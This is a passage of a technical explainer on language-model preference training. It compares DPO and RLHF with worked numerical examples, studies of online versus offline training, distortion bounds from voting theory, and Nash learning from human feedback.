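where $n(a,b)$ is the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$, and $d$ is the KL divergence between the observed and predicted win rates. If some policy predicts every win rate exactly, the sum is zero and the weights $n$ don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the most frequently compared pairs best at the expense of the others.

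Gopalan and colleagues assume that all raters share one reward and that votes are unlimited, so the policy is the only source of error. In their main example, three responses a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model produces each with probability 1/3. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, which multiplies b's weight by $e^{\theta}$, divides a's by the same factor and leaves c's unchanged. Raising b's probability relative to c's therefore lowers a's relative to c's. The table shows the exact solutions for $\beta = 1$.

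| Training | a | b | c | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between b and c | 16% | 54% | 30% | 0.87 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between b and c, DPO raises b's probability to match its 73% win rate against c. This halves the probability of a, the best response, and leaves the policy with a lower average reward than the reference model. RLHF does better with the same limited policy because its second step scores a policy by the rewards of the responses it produces, whereas DPO scores it by how well its probability ratios predict the votes. If the reward is accurate, the RLHF optimum cannot have a lower average reward than the reference model.

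The comparison favours RLHF by assuming an accurate reward. Reward networks have limits too, and in the earlier example with friendliness and precision, a linear reward reversed a unanimous preference. When raters disagree, usually no single reward fits all the win rates, so both methods fit a compromise weighted by the pair frequencies. In DPO, the limits of the policy add a second compromise, weighted by the same frequencies.

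The example does not show how much this matters for a model with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that would leave the RLHF optimum unchanged, at least when beta is large. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. But they compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two DPO variants, not with RLHF, and the extra numbers might also help by absorbing noise in the labels.

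### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose raters compare only a and b, and 70% prefer a. The reference model gives a and b 40% of the time each, and an unseen response c the other 20%. At a beta of 1, the DPO loss is lowest when a is 7/3 times as likely as b. Two very different policies satisfy this:

| Policy | a | b | c | DPO loss | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 24% | 20% | 0.61 | 0.07 |
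| Second | 0.7% | 0.3% | 99% | 0.61 | 1.54 |

The DPO loss doesn't distinguish between the two policies, because c appears in no comparison and DPO never measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses. In RLHF, the second policy would be optimal only if the reward model scored c about 5.6 points above a. The comparisons don't determine c's reward either, so RLHF depends on how the reward network generalises to c. But given that reward, the KL penalty determines how often the policy should give c.

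Raheja and Pochhi point out that the derivation of DPO links the policy to the KL penalty only at the optimum, so nothing holds the policy near the reference model during training. They also report a 2024 theorem by Song and colleagues on what guarantees convergence to the best policy. DPO and similar offline methods need data that cover whatever any candidate policy might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the best policy produces, because it samples the current policy's responses as it trains. Song and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples.

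The theorem is about guarantees, and Gopalan and colleagues note that DPO might not select the policy in Song's counterexample. Their own example shows that coverage isn't enough either, because DPO lowers the average reward even though the reference model gives all three responses equally often.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports on models that adjust sound settings and must write them in a fixed format. With a low beta, DPO models broke the format, which the paper attributes to DPO supervising only the two responses in each comparison. Models trained online with GRPO, the variant of PPO described earlier, kept to the format every time, even with no KL penalty. However, their reward deducted a point for any formatting error, which accounts for part of the difference.

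### When one response always wins

If every rater prefers one response, the DPO loss has no minimum. Suppose the reference model gives a winner and a loser equally often, and the policy gives the winner with probability $p$. The loss on each comparison is then

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \log\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loser's probability falls toward zero as $p$ approaches 1, whatever the value of beta. To reach a loss of 0.01, the policy must reduce that probability to 1% if beta is 1, and to about one in $10^{20}$ if beta is 0.1. A larger beta therefore slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Raheja and Pochhi credit a 2023 paper by Azar and colleagues with a remedy for this overfitting.

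The idealised version of RLHF has the same problem, but if early stopping or a penalty on large scores keeps the reward gap finite, beta affects the policy again. With a gap of 3 points, the RLHF policy produces the losing response 4.7% of the time at a beta of 1 and 18% of the time at a beta of 2. At a beta of 0.1, it still almost never produces the losing response.

Raters are seldom unanimous, but when each pair has only one label, a network that memorises the labels fits every pair as if they were. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) flipped labels at random to test which kind of model memorises more easily. Starting from the same network, a DPO model learned all the flipped labels, while a separate reward model did no better than chance. They suggest that the output layers explain the difference.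 A reward model reduces each response to one number through a single small layer, while DPO's implicit reward sums a log-ratio for every token, using a layer that covers the whole vocabulary.

This makes DPO more likely than RLHF to treat one rater's choice as if every rater would make the same choice. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) analyses several remedies, including IPO, which changes the loss to limit overfitting, and a variant that adds a stronger chi-squared penalty.

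### Why the preferred response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become rarer. Suppose each starts at 10%. A policy that gives the winner 5% and the loser 0.5% has the same loss as one that gives them 18% and 1.8%. In the first case, the probability that the two responses lose goes to others that may not appear in the data. Razin and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the winner's probability.

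Displacement occurs because a network's parameters affect many responses at once. If each response had its own adjustable score, raising the winner's and lowering the loser's would always make the winner more likely. For example, suppose a prompt has a casual response, a fairly formal one and an extremely formal one, and the reference model gives them equally often. The policy can change only how strongly it favours formality, and each step up in formality multiplies a response's weight by the same factor. Raters compare only the first two responses, and 88% prefer the fairly formal one.

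At a beta of 1, DPO must multiply an answer's weight by about 7.4 for each step up in formality. The casual and preferred answers each start at a probability of 33% and fall to 2% and 12%, while the extremely formal answer, which no rater saw, rises to 87%. At a beta of 0.1, a 55% majority is enough to produce nearly the same policy.

RLHF would reach the same policy if its reward model scored answers by formality alone. It can do better if the reward model scores the extreme answer lower, or if developers notice that answer among the policy's samples and collect new comparisons. Training with DPO on a fixed data set allows neither correction. DPO+SFT modifies DPO by adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

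In the formality example, displacement occurs at the exact minimum of the loss, although explanations of it often focus on individual training steps. The outcome is even worse in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where the best response becomes rarer while the second-best becomes more common.

### The claim that DPO has a hidden assumption

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods match only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the response it beat. In terms of the reference model, the condition is

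$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \;>\; -\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

The condition fails if the reference model gives the rejected response too high a probability relative to the preferred one. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first of two answers, but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time. At a beta of 1, the RLHF optimum raises this to 21%, so the policy still usually gives the answer that most raters rejected. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for policies like this one, which give the preferred answer more often than the reference model does but still less than half the time.

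They are right that a policy can reduce the DPO loss while remaining in this region. They also point out that the gradient weakens as the policy improves. If the reference model's log-odds for the preferred response are −47 and beta is 0.1, the weight on that comparison falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.009 by the time the policy assigns the two responses equal probability.

The claim that DPO and RLHF then have different optima is less convincing. The proof lowers the DPO loss by making the preferred response more likely, but it leaves out the votes against that response. If the data include those votes, which are 30% of the total, the loss on them rises, and DPO's minimum is at 21%, the same as RLHF's. The paper's own appendix gives the same formula for both optima. If the data contain only votes for one response, DPO pushes that response's probability toward 1, but fitting a reward model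 to those votes would also widen the reward gap between the responses without limit. With votes in both directions, the failure comes from the objective that both methods share, which lets a strong bias in the reference model outweigh a majority of raters.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in their training data violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. This figure overstates the problem. The log of the probability ratio between two responses had a standard deviation of about 47, which differences in length and wording could easily produce. If these raw probabilities were unrelated to quality, about half the pairs would violate the condition.

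Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from the implicit reward gap inside the DPO loss:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The policy must then favour the preferred response by a larger margin to reach the same loss. With a large enough $\gamma$, the optimal policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. CPO limits how far the reference model can outweigh the labels, so it changes the objective as well as the training method.

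On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to a baseline's, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%. The gain was much larger when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference model by training it on the rejected responses from 20–40% of the data. With these references, the length-adjusted win rate was 24–28% for CPO and 15–17% for DPO, so the margin helps when the reference model is poor. The experiments didn't include online RLHF, so they don't test whether DPO and RLHF diverge when the condition fails.

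### Comparing DPO with online training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested whether the gap comes from the DPO loss or from the use of old responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they refreshed the copy that writes the responses from the model being trained. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model, semi-online DPO refreshed the copy every few updates, and online DPO refreshed it after every update. For comparison, they trained models online with GRPO.

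For ordinary chat prompts, an existing reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. For maths problems, a program checked the answers. The table gives Math500 accuracy for the models trained on maths. For the models trained on chat, it gives scores on the two chat benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
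| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh responses closed the gap, with online DPO matching GRPO on maths and scoring slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly lower on Arena-Hard. On maths, refreshing the copy that generates responses only every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, but the same interval made training on chat prompts unstable. Likelihood displacement was also mild, at least on maths, where the probability of the preferred responses did not fall much during online and semi-online training and adding a term to raise it brought no benefit.

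This is good evidence that offline data, rather than the DPO loss, accounts for most of the difference. But online DPO loses much of what distinguished DPO from RLHF, since it needs a separate reward model and repeated sampling. In some runs, the researchers also updated the reference model along with the copy, which removes the fixed anchor to the original model. All the experiments started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, so responses grew longer during chat training.

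Zhang and colleagues offer a second explanation, that online methods also benefit from an explicit reward model. In their experiment, a large reward model simulated the raters, so they knew the true preference probabilities. They trained one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with offline DPO and another with iterative DPO. Iterative DPO first fits a reward model to the original comparisons. It then repeatedly samples new responses from the policy, uses the reward model to label the best and worst, and applies DPO to those pairs. The new labels add no information about the raters beyond the original comparisons.

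Iterative DPO still did better, with an average win rate of 72.7% after three rounds, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. The reward model also predicted the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same network and learned from the same data.

To separate the effect of the reward model from that of fresh responses, the researchers trained a DPO model on the original responses but replaced the all-or-nothing labels with a mixture of those labels and the reward model's predicted probabilities. A predicted win rate of 70% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 instead of an infinite one, so this also reduces the problem with responses that always win. The average win rate rose to 68.0%, about halfway between offline and iterative DPO. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and fresh responses probably account for much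 of the remaining gap.

Iterative training can also amplify a reward model's errors. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. When they flipped 45%, which made the labels nearly random, offline DPO won 37.6% of comparisons and iterative DPO only 11.3%. The reward model had learned little, but each round treated its choice of best and worst responses as certain. Closely divided raters also produce nearly random comparisons, so iterative training may turn a small error in estimating their preferences into a large change in the policy.

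Developers haven't settled on one approach. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares offline DPO, online DPO and several ways of combining them.

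## How far the objective can depart from average satisfaction

RLHF and DPO both favour Y in the X, Y, Z example when comparisons are evenly spread. Whether this serves the raters on average depends on how much they value each response, which their choices don't show.

### The same comparisons with opposite answers

Suppose raters always pick the response they value more. In the example, 60% of raters rank the responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. The table gives two sets of utilities that fit these rankings.

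| Case | Raters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First | Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Second | 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second | 40% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Second | Average | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Y is the best choice in the first case, because X's supporters like Y almost as much as X. In the second case X is the best choice. The raters make exactly the same choices in both cases, so a method that learns only from comparisons must treat the cases alike. If it chooses Y, it loses nearly three quarters of the available utility in the second case, and if it chooses X, it loses about a third in the first.

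Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for every deterministic way of turning comparisons into a reward, there is some population for which the method ranks responses differently from their average utility, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers raters who always pick the response they value more. Procaccia and colleagues extended it to Bradley–Terry raters, and Shirali and colleagues to any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the utility gap. Two responses and two types of rater are enough to produce the mismatch.

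Shirali and colleagues also prove that when comparisons are anonymous, no estimator that minimises an average loss over the data, as the usual ones do, can consistently recover how much the gap between two responses varies across raters. Their correction to DPO therefore needs two comparisons from each rater.

Shirali and colleagues use another theorem to justify average utility as the standard. Comparisons determine a rater's utilities only up to an added constant, so a sensible way of combining utilities should rank responses the same way whatever those constants are. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum does this. Maximising the utility of the worst-off group does not, for example, because adding a constant to one group's utilities can change which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because any others would need a strong justification.

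Weighting groups equally does not settle how to scale their satisfaction, because a model fitted on the assumption that all groups are equally careful will give more influence to a group that chooses more consistently.

### Measuring the loss

An impossibility theorem shows that a method sometimes chooses wrongly, but not how much utility this costs. To measure the cost, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt the concept of distortion from voting theory. If $\bar{u}(\pi)$ is the average utility of a policy's responses, the distortion of a method is

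$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\max_{\pi}\,\bar{u}(\pi)}{\bar{u}(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

A distortion of 2 means that, for the worst possible population, the method delivers half the average utility it could have delivered.

The analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that can represent any distribution. Each rater values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the same eta for all raters. On this scale, eta measures how reliably raters distinguish the best possible response from the worst. Gölz and colleagues use 4.6 as an illustration, at which a rater picks the worst response over the best 1% of the time.

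Classical work on distortion assumes that voters always choose their favourite, and under that assumption the distortion of Borda count is infinite. Suppose 60% of raters value response a at 0.01 and b at 0, while 40% value b at 1 and a at 0. Response a wins 60% of the comparisons, although its average utility is 0.006 and b's is 0.4. The ratio of b's average utility to a's grows without limit as the value the majority places on a approaches 0.

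Inconsistent raters prevent this. At an eta of 4.6, the nearly indifferent majority chooses a only 51% of the time, while the minority chooses b 99% of the time, so b wins 69% of the comparisons. The randomness in raters' choices carries some information about how strongly they feel, and the question is how much of it remains after pooling.

### Bounding the logistic curve with straight lines

If the probability of choosing a response were a linear function of the utility gap, averaging the choices would also average the utilities, and the response with the highest average utility would win. The logistic curve isn't straight, but it lies between two straight lines. For gaps between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing the better response exceeds 50% by at most $k_{\max}$ times the gap and by at least $k_{\min}$ times the gap, where

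$$k_{\max} = \frac{\eta}{4}, \qquad k_{\min} = \sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The steeper line is tangent to the curve at zero, and the shallower one joins the curve's points at zero and at the widest gap. At an eta of 4.6, the slopes are 1.15 and 0.49. A gap of 0.1 raises the probability by 11 percentage points, but a gap of 1 raises it by only 49. Weak preferences therefore have more influence per unit of utility than strong ones.

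Averaging these limits over the raters gives

$$k_{\min}\,\bar{u}(a) - k_{\max}\,\bar{u}(b) \;\le\; P(a \succ b) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; k_{\max}\,\bar{u}(a) - k_{\min}\,\bar{u}(b)$$

If a wins at least half its comparisons with b, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so b's average utility is at most $\kappa$ times a's, where

$$\kappa = \frac{k_{\max}}{k_{\min}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

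At $\eta = 4.6$ this ratio is about 2.34, so with only two responses, the one that wins more often has at least 43% of the other's average utility. The ratio approaches $\eta/2$ as $\eta$ grows.

### What no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below $\kappa$ if each rater provides only one comparison and there are many responses. For example, suppose that eta is 4.6 and 2.3% of raters value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With these group sizes, a randomly chosen rater is equally likely to prefer either response in any pair. The special response has an average utility of 0.023 and the others have 0.0098, but the data can't show which response is special.

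Collecting several comparisons from each rater could reveal that a few people choose the same response every time. Even then, the bound holds for RLHF and any other method that gives a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other by majority, no more probability than a uniformly random choice would. Nash learning from human feedback, which chooses a policy by its win rates against other policies, guarantees exactly $\kappa$.

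In this example, the special response has more than twice the average utility of the others, but choosing another response lowers average utility by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is large because nearly everyone finds every response almost worthless. Adding 0.5 to every rater's utility for every response would reduce the ratio to 1.03. Distortion therefore depends on where zero utility is set, which comparisons don't determine.

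### The range for RLHF without a KL limit

Without a KL limit, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most $\kappa^2$. The proof uses the straight lines twice. The Borda winner beats a randomly drawn opponent at least half the time, so it has at least $1/\kappa$ of the average utility of the sampled responses. It also beats those opponents at least as often as the response with the highest average utility does. Combining the two facts introduces the second factor of $\kappa$.

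RLHF can do worse than $\kappa$ because two responses of very different average utility can be compared mainly through a third. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve response b. A small group of raters likes b most and a somewhat less, another small group likes only a, and everyone else slightly prefers c. With suitable group sizes, a ties with b while c narrowly beats b. Response c then gets the highest Borda count, although at $\eta = 4.6$ the average utility of a can be 3.1 times that of c.

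The table gives the bounds at three levels of consistency. The second column shows how often a rater picks the worst possible response over the best.

| Eta | Wrong choices at the widest gap | Minimum for any method | RLHF at least | RLHF at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25 |

For large eta, RLHF's distortion lies between about $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$. DPO has the same bounds because its idealised optimum is the same.

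The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent, which corresponds to a higher eta. A consistent rater chooses the better response nearly every time whether the gap between responses is moderate or enormous, so the choices carry less information about the size of the gap. A higher eta meant fewer wrong labels in Sun and colleagues' simulations, but those raters shared one reward, and the aim was to recover how that reward ranks responses. A lower eta also has a drawback, because developers need more comparisons to estimate the win rates accurately enough.

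### Why a KL limit can make the distortion exponential

With a KL limit, the fair comparison is with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues use a fixed limit on the divergence instead of a penalty, but show that the policy for any penalty is also optimal under some limit. They construct populations for which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with eta. The table adapts their construction to an eta of 10.

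| Raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

Response c is nearly everyone's favourite, and a beats b in 73% of direct comparisons. Suppose developers draw c so often that raters rarely compare a with b. The fitted rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Response b does so about 5.5 times in 10,000, mostly because of the few people who strongly prefer it, and a does so about 3.7 times. The fitted reward of b is therefore about 0.38 points higher than that of a, although a has 200 times the average utility. For b to rank above a, c must be about 2,700 times as common in the comparisons as either of them.

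Without a KL penalty this error would be harmless, because the policy would always give c. But suppose the reference model gives a and b half the time each and practically never gives c. The policy can't make c common without a very large divergence, so it can effectively only shift probability between a and b. At a beta of 0.1 it gives b 98% of the time, and its average utility is about 0.003, compared with 0.05 for the reference model and 0.098 for a policy that favoured a just as strongly.

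The exponential growth comes from the size of the minority. As $\eta$ rises, the rate at which the majority mistakenly chooses $b$ over $c$ falls in proportion to $e^{-\eta}$, so a minority that shrinks at the same rate can still lift $b$ above $a$.

The Borda theorem can't rule out such cases because it describes only the order of the rewards. That order is enough to identify the final response when there is no KL limit, but under a limit the policy usually gives several responses, and the gaps between their rewards determine which changes are worth the divergence. In the example, c's reward is 7.5 points above b's. At a beta of 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of c over b by about $10^{33}$, so the optimal policy still favours c unless the reference model produced c less than about once in $10^{33}$ samples.

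The example can still apply in practice, because PPO would almost certainly never sample c even if the reference model produced it once in a trillion samples. The policy would then have to choose between a and b, as in the theorem.

The failure also occurs only if most of the compared responses are ones that the reference model hardly ever produces. This could happen if developers train on comparisons of other models' answers. As of 2025, Gölz and colleagues had not determined how large RLHF's distortion can be when the responses come from the reference model itself. The lower bound of about eta still applies in that case.

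### Comparing only neighbours

All the upper bounds for RLHF assume developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. If the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, the distortion is unbounded at any eta, even without a KL limit.

The construction uses a chain of responses and three equally large groups of raters. Each new response is worth nothing to the group that valued the previous response most, but the other two groups value it slightly more than the previous one. The table shows the first five responses at an eta of 4.6.

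| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 | 54.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 52.2% |

Each response narrowly beats the previous one because two groups gain and one loses. But the losing group loses more than the other two gain together, so average utility falls. The logistic curve flattens at large utility gaps, so the large loss reduces support for the new response less than it would if support changed linearly with the gap.

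If raters almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step, so the last response scores highest. Average utility falls to 0.18 by the tenth response and approaches zero as the chain grows. The tenth response would lose about two thirds of direct comparisons with the first, but raters rarely see that pair.

A developer who tests each new model only against the previous one could in principle see a similar pattern, where each model narrowly beats the last but satisfaction falls overall. Gölz and colleagues raise a related concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the same kind of Bradley–Terry fit and selects new and highly ranked models for comparison more often. They do not show that its rankings are wrong, but the top-ranked model need not be the one that serves the average user and task best.

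### When the compromise wins

The extreme cases require unusual populations, but a milder failure can occur with only three groups and ordinary sampling. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally large groups of raters, each with an eta of 1, who judge summaries of different lengths.

| Raters | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
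| Last third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, and nobody strongly wants them. But they have the highest Borda count, because when they are compared with either alternative, two of the three groups slightly prefer them. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

The size of the effect depends on beta. Medium summaries win each comparison only 50.3% of the time, so their reward is 0.013 points higher. If the reference model gives the three lengths equally often, the optimal policy produces medium summaries 36% of the time at a beta of 0.1 and 64% of the time at a beta of 0.01. A policy that maximised average utility with the same KL penalty would produce them less than 2% of the time at a beta of 0.1. At a beta of 0.1, RLHF mainly fails to take advantage of the strong preferences for short and long summaries,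 but at 0.01 it replaces many of those summaries with medium ones.

### Incentives to misreport

The bounds also assume that raters answer honestly. Raters can't show in a comparison how strongly they feel, so those with strong preferences may misreport to gain influence. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to online ratings, where some users give extreme scores to pull the overall rating toward their own view.

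Misreporting can raise or lower average utility. In the X, Y, Z example, X's supporters can put X first if enough of them claim to prefer Z to Y. This lowers average utility from 0.94 to 0.60 with the first set of utilities and raises it from 0.18 to 0.68 with the second. Each supporter would gain 0.1 with the first set and 0.9 with the second, so if misreporting takes some effort, they are more likely to do it when it raises average utility. But the developers would see the same comparisons in both cases.

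Tactical raters could also remove the randomness that keeps the distortion finite. A rater who wants to influence the model has no reason to choose almost at random between two responses they value nearly equally. In the earlier two-response example, the 60% of raters who valued a at 0.01 could choose it every time, as if they strongly preferred it. Response a would then win, although b's average utility is 67 times as high.

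Park and colleagues propose a scheme in which each rater, instead of choosing one answer, gives a probability distribution over the answers to show how much they like each one. They assume that raters care only about how close the combined opinion is to their own and what their feedback costs them. The scheme sets those costs so that truthful reporting is in each rater's interest. Developers would need a way to impose the costs, perhaps through pay, and the guarantee applies only to raters whose motives fit the model.

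### How often the worst cases occur

A distortion bound describes the worst-case population, and real populations may be much easier to serve. Shirali and colleagues tested the usual methods in a less extreme case, using a language model and simulated raters.

One experiment relabelled the HH-RLHF data set using three simulated types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. Each pair of responses got its label from one type chosen at random. Llama-3-8B was then fine-tuned on these labels, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model ranked the two responses in the same order as the three types' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the DPO model did so on 67.4%.

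When models were trained on labels that all three types agreed on, which in theory are enough to recover the average reward, agreement rose to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for DPO. Pooling therefore accounts for only about four percentage points of error in each method. Most of DPO's errors must have another cause, since they remained when the labels contained the right information. But simulated preferences about length are simpler than real disagreements about values, and a high rate of agreement can hide a few very serious errors.

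### Whether compromise is a fault

Average utility may also be the wrong standard for some decisions. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and a developer might reasonably want that from a model that serves everyone. If we take the utilities in the summary example at face value, medium summaries give every group a utility of 1, while short and long summaries each give two of the three groups 0. A developer who cared most about the worst-off users would choose medium.

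That defence relies on comparing utility levels between groups, but preference data doesn't reveal those levels. Borda count also doesn't reliably protect minorities, as the college example shows.

Shirali and colleagues treat the choice of standard as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

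## Objectives that replace the pooled reward or the KL penalty

Researchers have proposed changes to four parts of RLHF and DPO: the rule that combines the comparisons, the information raters give, the single reward and the KL penalty. None of their papers reports a test at the scale of today's deployed models, so the case for these changes is based on proofs, simulations and experiments with small models.

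### Nash learning: a game between policies

Nash learning from human feedback dispenses with the reward model. Instead of scoring responses one at a time, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. It can represent any set of win rates, including cycles. The method then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

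$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In the corresponding game, two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response the rater prefers wins. The players have the same options, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. By the minimax theorem, some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use that policy, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

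Without a KL penalty, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats on average. Kreweras introduced this rule in 1965 and Fishburn developed it in 1984. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so in the X, Y, Z example Nash learning gives X every time. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove the connection and use the same 60–40 population, with colours as the responses, to show that RLHF can override a majority.

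With unlimited data, Nash learning's answer doesn't depend on how often raters see each pair, because it uses only the win rates, and those stay the same. RLHF, by contrast, switches from X to Y when Z's share of the samples exceeds 20%.

### A cycle worked by hand

Now suppose there is no Condorcet winner because 40% of raters rank the responses X > Y > Z, 35% rank them Y > Z > X, and 25% rank them Z > X > Y.

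| Pair | Win rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 65% | 0.30 |
| Y over Z | 75% | 0.50 |
| Z over X | 60% | 0.20 |

The margin is the share of raters who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. Any policy that always gives one response loses to an opponent that always gives the response that beats it. The equilibrium therefore mixes all three, with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$ that make it break even against each response:

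$$\text{against X: } 0.2z = 0.3y, \qquad \text{against Y: } 0.3x = 0.5z, \qquad \text{against Z: } 0.5y = 0.2x$$

The solution returns X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

If raters judge all pairs equally often, the average win rates are 52.5% for X, 55% for Y and 42.5% for Z. RLHF with a very weak penalty would therefore always give Y, the response that Nash learning gives least often.

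Maximal lotteries are also not monotonic, meaning that a response can become less likely when raters rank it higher, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Suppose 5% of all raters switch from X, Y, Z to Y, X, Z. The margin of X over Y falls to 0.20, and the lottery now gives X 56% of the time instead of 50%. If those raters switched back, they would rank X higher, but its probability would fall to 50%. This cannot happen under Borda count, which is monotonic.

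In a maximal lottery, adding an exact copy of a response only splits that response's probability between the copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the result, however close it is to the original.

### What the game guarantees

Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater, which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the proof uses the straight-line bounds on the logistic curve only once. The Nash policy's distortion is therefore at most $\kappa$, which is 2.3 at $\eta = 4.6$, while RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least 3.1.

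Gölz and colleagues prove that the guarantee also holds under a KL limit that applies to both players, so Nash learning with this limit avoids RLHF's exponential failure. In the earlier example of that failure, RLHF favoured b over a because of their results against a third response. Nash learning compares a and b directly and moves toward a, which beats b 73% of the time.

That advantage depends on an accurate preference model. In the example, only about one comparison in 3.7 million is between a and b, so in practice the model would have to infer their win rate from other pairs.

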